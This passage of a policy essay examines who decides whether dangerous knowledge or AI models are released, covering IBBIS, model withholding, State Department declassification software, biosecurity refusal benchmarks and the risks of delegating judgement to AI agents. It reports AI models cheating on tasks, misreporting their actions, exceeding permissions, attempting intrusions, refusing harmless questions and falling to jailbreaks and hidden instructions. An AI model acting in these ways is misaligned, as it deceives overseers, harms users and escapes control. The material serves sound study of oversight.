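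A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS, stating who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Experts review the request. The project's researchers sorted the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they are, so an applicant can receive a summary without the software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. Microsoft, where the project began, gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

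This is delegation in the full sense, because IBBIS decides who sees the data without the authors having to approve each reader. It spares scientists the awkwardness of judging strangers or favouring people they know. The authors and the journal still made the larger decision to give vetted readers access at all. A vetting body can refuse the right person or approve the wrong one, and once the wrong person has the file, the signed agreement may be little help.

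### A flaw published in full, and a skill removed

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, made a different decision in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the key's strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits, for example, divides the work by about 18 billion billion.

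Anthropic's likely reasons for publishing follow from the rule for sharing. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers had no real signatures to forge and H was close to zero. The benefit was large because the flaw might otherwise have entered a standard that millions of people would use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Google had withheld its quantum circuits because the cryptography they threatened protects money that people already hold. The two decisions differed mainly because of how many people depended on the broken system.

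The Chinese company Moonshot tried to restrict one ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro while giving away the rest. Before releasing the model on 23 October 2026, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because a model that writes software well can also work out how to break it.

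Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Moonshot can't take them back or watch how people use them, so its engineers had to build the restriction into the model before release. A skilled user could still try to restore the missing ability with further training.

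### Withholding a whole model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites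 without authorisation.

OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 because of what the model might do while working for a well-meaning user, whereas a bird flu paper is dangerous because of what a reader might do with it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company still released GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

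Withholding the newer model also left the older one, GPT-6 Astra, in use. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 while working on the failings. It published the safety report for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), on 17 November, so the public waited about seven weeks for a successor.

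Google chose to release Gemini 4 Argon in phases, starting on 30 September with a group of trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes the program as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners. According to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, these defenders receive a version without the usual guardrails on cyber work. Paying developers and subscribers will get access later, once Google has strengthened its protections against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Google said it needed this phased approach to release such capabilities safely.

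The reasoning is the same as for warning a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Google says Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. But Google's motives may have been mixed. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some employees had found the model's performance lacking. Google called the report inaccurate. Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company announces a cautious release because its product is dangerous or because it is unfinished.

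### Who had the final say

OpenAI's written rules let its executives decide. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* names Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair, and gives the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. An earlier version of the rules, which ETV Bharat reported on in 2023, also let leadership decide and explicitly gave the board the right to reverse its decisions.

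On paper, OpenAI's leadership had the final say over GPT-6.1, unless the board chose to hold the model back. The framework covers severe harms, so the dishonesty and overreach that Jain described may not have triggered it. In that case, the same executives would have made an ordinary product decision. Jain explained the outcome to reporters, but news accounts attribute the decision to the company and name no individual who made it. The researchers who raised the alarm had no authority to hold the model back, and their objections prevailed because people above them agreed.

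Google's rules are less specific about who decides. Its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves approval to internal governance councils when a model reaches a danger threshold, and press reports attribute the Argon decision to Google as a whole. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who had to inform the board and a trust that helps choose the board's members. At all three companies, the people who could give approval were also responsible for the company's commercial success.

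Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI distrust that arrangement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described debates at and around the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter said they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

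Reserving a model for internal use is a weaker restriction than it sounds. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. If a company keeps running a model it has withheld, p0 includes both the chance that the model itself does harm and the chance that somebody else builds one like it. The company also benefits from being the only user of a very powerful tool, which might make executives too willing to call a model unfit for everyone else.

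### Should scientists carry the duty themselves?

Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, examine what they call the maximalist claim, that scientists alone are responsible for dealing with the risk of their studies being misused because they are well placed to judge how others could misuse them. History gives this view some support. Szilard recognised the danger of a chain reaction when the War Office did not, and the advisory board on bird flu changed its mind partly because Fouchier corrected its understanding of his results.

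Lev and Keren argue that the benefits of science do not always outweigh the risks, so they reject the view that knowledge is so valuable that researchers should spend their time producing it and leave misuse to others. The philosopher Heather Douglas raises another objection in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). If scientists refuse to think about the consequences of their work, somebody else must do it for them, and that person would need the power to interfere, so the scientists would lose some of their freedom.

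Scientists who accept the duty still need a way to carry it out. One option is the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will occur. Lev and Keren object that it gives scientists little guidance. In the bird flu case, for example, a cautious person could have feared either that an attacker would use the mutations or that laboratories watching for a natural outbreak would fail to recognise them.

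Scientists could instead weigh the risks against the benefits, but Lev and Keren argue that scientists' biases and limited knowledge make them prone to error. As an invented example, suppose a paper would bring $30 million in benefits and add $40 million in expected harm. An author who overestimates the benefit by half puts it at $45 million and publishes. Authors have a strong incentive to overestimate it, since publication brings them jobs, grants and prizes while strangers bear most of the risk. Evans and colleagues feared the opposite bias in regulators.

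Scientists also lack some of the facts. Michael Selgelid's *A Tale of Two Studies* (2007) discusses the mousepox paper, whose danger depended partly on whether hostile groups had access to smallpox. Intelligence agencies might know something about that, but the paper's authors and editors had no way to find out. An intelligence officer, though, might not understand how hard the experiment was to repeat, so each side has only part of what is needed to estimate p1 and p0.

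Lev and Keren would therefore divide the responsibility between scientists and other agents who can analyse the risks with less bias and more complete information. This seems right, but outside bodies also make mistakes. The War Office misjudged Szilard's patent, and the bird flu board first recommended a restriction that nobody could put into practice. Scientists would also keep an important part of the responsibility, because an outside body can judge only the cases that reach it. Someone in the laboratory has to notice the danger and decide to report it.

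The argument over AI companies is similar, but much more money is involved. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right about GPT-6.1 but finds it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI made the decision at all. Customers were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and trailing companies have a strong incentive to release whatever they have. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. Several academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* also praised the decision but did not want to depend on the company's goodwill. Fazl Barez of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate peculiar, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes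 fail.

The comparison with cars supports having an outside judge, because carmakers must meet safety standards that they do not set themselves. But a regulator can test brakes with well-understood methods, whereas the people who best understand a new AI model usually work for its developer. Barez worries that companies could capture the rules for their own benefit, and a regulator that depends on them for expertise would be especially vulnerable. For now, the US government's process for examining models before release is voluntary. Google took part with Argon, so officials get an early look at the model but presumably have no power to stop its release.

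## How much of this work do automated systems already do, and how well?

The US State Department already uses software to decide whether to release secret diplomatic cables, the written messages between Washington and its embassies. Like reviewers of inventions, reviewers of cables have to judge whether publication would do harm. The department has released unusually detailed figures on how well its software performs.

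By executive order, classified records of lasting historical value become public automatically after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them. A cable that nobody has time to read could therefore be released with its secrets still in it. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the department's review program, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that his staff were reviewing more than 100,000 cables a year and would have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. Classified emails will follow in much larger numbers.

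### Release, withhold or unsure

The department began a pilot in October 2022. Its data scientists trained a machine-learning program on the cables from 1995 and 1996 and the decisions that human reviewers had made about them in 2020 and 2021. The program gives each new cable a score between 0 (similar to cables that reviewers released) and 1 (similar to cables they withheld).

Two cut-offs turn the score into a decision. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model marks cables scoring below 0.10 for release and those above 0.90 for withholding. It labels the rest as unsure and leaves them to a person. Staff can move each cut-off separately, so they can demand more certainty for one decision than for the other.

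The team tested the model on about 78,000 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. Its decisions to release matched the reviewers' 99.29% of the time, and its decisions to withhold matched 81.43% of the time. Charlston says the team deliberately made the model overprotective.

The model's first real use was on the 121,536 cables from 1998. Reviewers read a sample, and the data scientists retrained the model on it to reflect newer topics and current sensitivities. The model then sorted all the cables in 20 minutes. Its confidence was low for 47,218 of them, so the team checked some of its high-confidence decisions, retrained it with the results and ran it again.

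| 1998 cables | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for release | 60% | 91% |
| Marked for withholding | 1% | 1% |
| Unsure | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with release | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
| Reviewers agreed with withholding | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 58.1% of 405 checked |

Stehle and colleagues traced the disagreement behind the 58.1% to human reviewers who had misread the guidance on what to declassify, rather than to the software. They report that the problem went away once the department had gone over the policy with the reviewers. The reviewers had disagreed with the model about roughly 170 cables that it had marked for withholding. If the model had not been used, they might have released many of those cables without anyone noticing.

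People eventually decided 20% of the 1998 cases, including every cable that stayed secret. The department accepted the model's decision to release the other 80%, some 97,000 cables. Charlston had promised a process "with human experts exercising final judgment", but for these cables people only chose the cut-offs and checked random samples.

The department lets software release a cable without individual approval but never lets it withhold one. This policy suits its material, because a 25-year-old cable is seldom dangerous and the law already favors disclosure. It would be a poor model for deciding whether to publish a new way to make a virus spread. As the first section suggested, a journal worried about irreversible mistakes might do the opposite and let software withhold a paper but not release one without individual approval.

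The agreement rate on releases also overstates how well the software performs. The department released 98% of the 1998 cables in the end, so a system that released everything would have been right 98% of the time. A better test is the share of sensitive cables that the model released. If reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of the 97,000 cables it released, that is about 490 cables. Reviewers withheld another 2,400 or so, which means the model released roughly one in six of the cables that a person would have kept secret. This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten disagreements in the sample, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of them.

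Officials accept some risk of this kind. Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* describes a 2023 meeting at which someone asked Eric Stein, the official in charge, whether errors could release records that should stay secret. He answered, "Should we just not release anything then and keep the status quo?" His comparison with the status quo is fair, since tired reviewers with a growing pile of cables also make mistakes. It would be more convincing if the department had measured how often two reviewers disagree when they read the same cable separately.

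### More use, less news

By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and staff had begun trying it on another type of file, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). They were also working on a version that could recognise other agencies' secrets in cables, which had confused the original model. In December 2024 an official told the department's outside committee of historians that he hoped AI would speed up declassification from 2025 (Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation, *Minutes*, 2024).

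The State Department does not appear to have published accuracy figures for any year after 1998. Its *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) mentions only that the department was still publishing cables from 1997 that the software had helped to review. PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) reports that the department also cancelled the historians' meetings for September and December 2025, which were one of the places where outsiders could ask about the software's accuracy.

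In June 2026, *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (Powers, 2026) informed other agencies that they no longer need to ask the department before releasing most of its information dated 2006 or earlier. The waiver replaces a review of each document with a cutoff date and a list of exempt categories, and involves no AI. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification across the government, expects the change to make declassification faster.

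### Rules inside the model and filters outside it

AI models decide whether to share dangerous knowledge far more often than any government office does. When someone asks a chatbot about a dangerous virus, the system answers or refuses without a person approving the reply first. Most of what it could reveal is already published, but a model can gather scattered findings, explain them and correct a beginner's mistakes, so even an answer containing only public facts may make misuse more likely.

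Developers divide this work between the model and separate software. They write rules for how a model should behave, publish some of them, and train the model to follow them. A trained model can take account of the whole conversation. It might explain to a worried parent how a toxin affects the body but decline to explain how to purify the toxin. The weakness is that users can try to sway its judgement, for example by inventing a sympathetic story.

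A filter is a separate program that reads the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything in a forbidden category. It usually covers fewer subjects and makes cruder distinctions than the model does, but it can still block an answer that a user has persuaded the model to give. The developer can also change it without retraining the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the contents list of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which covers the two layers separately, as safety training and real-time safeguards. Developers can add another layer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks.

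The division matters for responsibility because people decide a different amount in each layer. Someone at the company chooses the filter's categories and how cautious it should be, much as the State Department's staff chose their cut-offs. People also choose the principles and training behind the model's own judgement, but they may not be able to predict how the model will treat a particular question.

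### Refusing too little and too much

The best public comparison of how models handle such questions is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions and sorted them by danger. The most dangerous 249 concern topics such as obtaining live pathogens or evading the checks on synthetic DNA, and a model should refuse to answer them for nearly everyone. Another 149 concern research methods that a model should explain only to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though the specialists deliberately wrote many of them to fall just short of dangerous.

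The researchers asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. They counted blocked replies as refusals and had three smaller AI models vote on whether each of the other replies contained what the user had asked for. A reply counted as a refusal if it gave a general lecture on safety instead of the requested method, but as an answer if it gave the method with a warning attached.

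DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the questions that a model should refuse to answer for an ordinary user. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them, the highest rate of any model. But it answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. The unnecessary refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 clustered in the subjects closest to those a model should refuse to discuss, so virologists and biosafety officers would encounter them more often than ordinary biology students, who rarely would.

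A system can refuse more dangerous questions without also refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of the dangerous questions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless ones it answered hardly changed. An outside filter accounted for none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter that could distinguish most of the dangerous questions from the harmless ones.

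Over the same weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, although the questions and grading were identical. Of the four models the researchers retested, only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at the same level. A government that had delegated decisions to one of the others would have seen its policy on dangerous knowledge change within weeks without deciding to change it.

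Most models answered every question about one dangerous subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. This subject also accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous answers from the four most cautious models, all of them Claude versions. Either the developers all overlooked it, or they disagree with SecureBio's specialists about how dangerous it is. The specialists admit that deciding what counts as dangerous involves subjective judgement.

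A cautious model also achieves little if a careless one is available, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions that called for refusal, and adding the answers of other models raised the total only to 388. Under the rule for sharing, p0 is already close to p1 for most of these questions, so one more refusal barely changes the risk. Caution still matters if the careless models are less capable, because their answers may be wrong. BioTIER records only whether a model supplied the requested content, so a wrong protocol counts the same as a working one.

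The benchmark also leaves out determined attackers, because its questions are single requests with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The security company Gray Swan tests such attacks, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes newer models. A single attempt to extract help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, a person who tried 24 times against GPT-6.2 Astra would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the company might notice and close the account first.

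### Finding one case in 1,700

A model should refuse to answer nearly three-quarters of BioTIER's questions when an ordinary user asks them. But almost all the inventions that a real screening office sees are harmless, so even a very accurate screen can flag more harmless inventions than dangerous ones.

Suppose the patent office receives 600,000 applications in a year and 356 of them need secrecy, which is the number of new secrecy orders in fiscal 2024. A program that catches 99% of the dangerous applications and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would find 352 of the 356, but it would also raise about 6,000 false alarms. Only about one in eighteen of its flags would be correct.

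How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged application. If experts then read it, the program is very useful, because they read about 6,350 applications instead of 600,000 and miss only four dangerous ones. At an hour each, the reading would occupy three or four people for a year. But if a flag automatically imposed secrecy, the office would wrongly silence about 6,000 inventors a year, nearly as many as the secrecy orders now in force.

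To make half its flags correct, the program would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless application in 1,700. The staff could get closer to that by raising the score needed for a flag, but the program would then miss more of the dangerous applications. They cannot choose the score from statistics alone, because it also depends on the choice of values described in the first section. The 6,000 false alarms are worth accepting to catch even one more dangerous invention if publishing it would be as bad as wrongly restricting 10,000 harmless ones, but not if it would be only as bad as wrongly restricting ten.

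A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. An equally accurate program of this kind, examining only the flagged applications, would confirm about 349 of the dangerous ones and only 60 of the harmless ones, so about 85% of the remaining flags would be right. But nearly every model in BioTIER missed the same subject, which is evidence that different programs make related mistakes. If two programs share a blind spot, the second will probably also clear a dangerous invention that the first one clears, and running more copies is unlikely to help.

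The State Department's task is easier in this respect, because about one cable in 50 needed to stay secret, compared with one application in 1,700 in this example. Its model can also mark a cable as uncertain, which keeps doubtful cases from being decided automatically. An invention screen could do the same, though with so few applications that need restricting, most of the doubtful ones would be harmless too.

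### Copying the people who came before

The example assumed that 356 applications needed secrecy, but 356 is only the number for which officials ordered it. A program trained on those orders would learn what officials tend to restrict, which may differ from what is dangerous.

Agreement with past decisions measures how well a program imitates the reviewers, so it counts an improvement on them as an error. Suppose past reviewers wrongly withheld every document that mentioned a certain country, and these made up a tenth of the files. A program that copied the reviewers perfectly would show 100% agreement despite being wrong about a tenth of the files, while a better program that avoided their mistake would show 90%. The State Department's 58.1% was an example of this problem, which the department discovered only because somebody investigated the surprisingly low figure. If the reviewers of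 2020 and 2021 had misread the guidance in the same way, the model would have learned the misreading, agreement would have been high, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

Events seldom show whether a decision to restrict or share a dangerous invention was right. Many other automated decisions can eventually be checked, as when a bank learns whether a borrower repays. Disasters are also too rare to supply the thousands of examples from which automated decision systems learn.

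Past decisions are also a poor guide to new kinds of danger. The patent office's known lists have no heading for biology, so a program trained on old secrecy orders would probably have few biological examples and learn to let biology through. The State Department deals with a milder form of this problem by having people review a fresh sample of cables and retraining the model. That works when this year's cables resemble last year's, but it would not have helped much with a surprise like the mousepox paper.

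BioTIER avoids part of the difficulty because its specialists judged the danger of each question directly instead of assuming that past refusals were correct. Their judgments still rest on agreement within a small group, but they can explain their reasons, and other experts can dispute them. An office could review its past decisions the same way by giving a sample to a new panel that does not know what the original reviewers or the program decided.

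### Whether the delegate cheats

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps that it chooses itself, so it has opportunities to cheat that a program that only scores text does not. Suppose an editor asks an agent to estimate p0 by searching five databases for rival work. The agent could search one, report that it had searched all five, and conclude that nobody else is close to the discovery. The report would look tidy, but the estimate would be meaningless.

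Reward hacking is researchers' term for when an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies whatever checks its work without doing what the user wanted. In December 2026 Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 东方财富网, adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

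*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Faisal notes that the estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models may mean little. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee. The company says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Neither imprecision nor a conflict of interest could easily explain a gap as wide as 0.8% to 62.8%.

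If a journal gave 10,000 manuscripts to an agent that cheated on 0.8% of them, 80 reviews would be worthless, and at 4.1% there would be 410. The real numbers could be lower, since Gray Swan chose situations in which cheating was possible. But agents might also cheat more when honest work fails, and if so, they will cheat most on the difficult manuscripts, where the editor most needs help. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that the institute's staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own systems.

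Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), another Chinese news report, lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These models are older than the best ones in Gray Swan's ranking, and the tests differ, so the figures do not show a trend. AISI also found that asking the models was an unreliable way to detect cheating. Their answers did not consistently disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute considers cheating especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, as it is for nearly every judgement about a dangerous invention.

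Using several agents to check one another may not solve this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% cheated themselves, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Agents on a panel that share a file of earlier reviews could therefore copy one another's shortcuts, even those already caught. Keeping the agents apart until each has reached a conclusion would remove this particular risk.

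Outsiders can also subvert an agent that otherwise works as intended. An author who wants to publish a manuscript could hide an instruction in the file for any AI reviewer to call the work harmless. Gray Swan tests agents against such hidden instructions. According to 东方财富网, fifteen different attacks gave a 94.3% chance of taking over Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and a 64.7% chance with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3% with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A journal that used either of the first two models would in effect let determined authors clear their own papers.

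## Why might a human being have to make the decision?

Engineers could reduce many of the faults described in the previous section by improving a filter or training an agent not to cheat. But several scientists and philosophers object to delegation for reasons that have little to do with how often the software makes mistakes. Some objections would apply to any machine, others only to machines that lack something people have.

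### Somewhere to put the blame

Norbert Wiener, who refused in 1947 to share his missile paper, returned to the subject of responsibility in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), a book about machines that learn. He describes what he calls gadget worshipers, who admire machines for their speed and accuracy and because they never talk back. He suspects that they also want to avoid personal responsibility for dangerous decisions. They might leave such a decision to chance, to superiors whose policies nobody may question, or to a device they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective. His examples include castaways who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks.

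This argument against delegation has three premises: people who must decide about a dangerous invention would like to escape blame, a machine lets them shift the blame to it, and people who expect no blame take less care. It follows that the decision should stay with someone who cannot pass it on. Wiener admits that the wish to escape blame is hard to establish in any particular case, but researchers have since looked for it in experiments.

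Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a code needed for payment. About 35% chose this, although it made the experiment take much longer. A control condition replaced ChatGPT with a plain computer program that did not come across as an agent, and was otherwise identical. This control mattered because any software puts some distance between giver and receiver, which alone might make people less generous.

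People who involved ChatGPT gave the stranger significantly less. Generous people, who would normally have given more, were more likely to involve it, so the difference did not arise because selfish people were drawn to the AI. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving an AI makes it morally easier to act selfishly. If they are right, people can shift blame more easily onto a system that converses and gives reasons than onto a keyword filter, because such a system seems more like somebody who could be responsible.

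This supports Wiener only in part. ChatGPT passed on a code, so the participants were hiding behind a messenger rather than delegating a judgement. They also gained by giving less, because they kept whatever they did not give away. A company that would profit from releasing a dangerous model has a similar incentive to act selfishly, but a patent screener does not.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked more than 5,600 people to choose between two charitable donations, with no personal gain from either. One paid for a mosquito net to protect one child, and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate, some to another participant and others to an AI. In the first of two studies, 17% of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second,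 much larger study, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. People who delegated rated their own responsibility lower than people who decided for themselves, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI.

But the reasons people gave do not fit Wiener's suspicion well. In the first study, 68 people delegated to the AI. Thirty of them wrote that it would make a better decision, and only 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 12 mentioned responsibility. Almost the same number in each group therefore admitted to avoiding responsibility, and most of the additional people who chose the AI said they trusted it.

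Participants who could delegate to an AI may have deceived themselves about its moral abilities. In the second study, some participants faced a real donation and others an imaginary one. Those who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities only slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was imaginary (2.63). An AI's abilities do not depend on whether the money is real, so Hüholt and Szech suspect that people raised their opinion of it to justify delegating.

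Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found that decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. The participants did not seem to foresee this. They were about as willing to delegate to people as to machines, and seemed to choose whatever would be best for the person affected. Escaping guilt may therefore be a result of delegating more often than a motive for it. But an editor who delegates in good faith could still end up taking less care.

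Vague instructions to a machine make it easier to evade responsibility. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025) summarises experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues in which participants earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% when they wrote rules for a machine to follow and about half when they chose the data to train it. When they only had to set the machine a goal, more than 84% cheated. Scientific American quotes a participant who told an AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Similarly, the head of a laboratory could tell an AI agent to be careful but keep the papers moving, without ever having to say that it should let a dangerous one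 through.

One reply to Wiener is that escaping a decision is sometimes reasonable. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, considers tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and honouring either one leaves a moral stain. In an example close to Wiener's own, sailors on a sinking raft draw lots to decide who goes overboard. Danaher finds this method acceptable because it does not judge anyone's worth. Making tragic choices for other people can also harm the person who makes them, and Danaher mentions the moderators who review traumatic material for social media companies. A machine would not suffer, so he thinks we should sometimes let one decide and accept that nobody bears the burden. He would allow this only for tragic choices, and only if people had good grounds to think the system reliable and able to deal with the conflicting values.

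Some decisions about dangerous inventions are tragic in this sense. The editors who handled the mousepox paper risked failing either the public or the researchers who might find a remedy. But unlike sailors who draw lots, who share the danger and agree to the method, the people a published virus might kill have not agreed to anything. Much of the difficulty also comes from poor estimates of the risk. An editor could improve these by working harder, but would have no incentive to do so if a machine could conveniently make the decision.

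The argument that people use machines to evade responsibility concerns a human weakness, so it applies to any machine, and a more impressive machine might make evasion more tempting. The argument also applies to delegation to other people. Wiener's list of places to hide from responsibility includes human superiors, and the American secrecy process provides several. The argument therefore supports naming a person who must answer for the outcome, whether or not software is involved.

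### Getting what was asked for

Wiener's other objection is that machines follow instructions literally. He retells W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish on a magic paw for £200. A man then arrives to say that their son has died in an accident at the factory where he worked, and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions in the same way. A machine programmed to win a war game would pursue victory even if its own side were wiped out, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

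Suppose a government instructs a system to minimise the harm that published inventions do. In one of the hypothetical cases in the first section, sharing an invention brought $50 million in benefits and $40 million in expected harm. The system would withhold that invention because its instructions didn't include the benefits. If the government instructed it to minimise complaints from inventors instead, it might release the inventions of those most likely to sue.

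Wiener thought the danger was greatest when nobody can check the result until the end. People usually get what they want by watching their progress and correcting mistakes as they go, and he said he would hate to ride in a self-steering car without a handle for taking over. Publishing a dangerous method in full leaves no chance to correct mistakes, but releasing it in stages lets people see what the first readers do with it before they release more.

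Today's language models infer much of what a user means, and few would take an instruction to minimise harm as an order to end scientific publishing. The problem now comes more from training, because developers reward whatever passes their checks. The agent that freed storage space by deleting another team's file followed its instructions in a way that hardly anyone could have meant. The best models in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheated, so developers can evidently reduce this fault a great deal. Literal-mindedness is therefore an objection to present machines, and to some much more than others. Neither a machine nor a human official can be told to guard against a danger that nobody has thought of, however well they understand their instructions.

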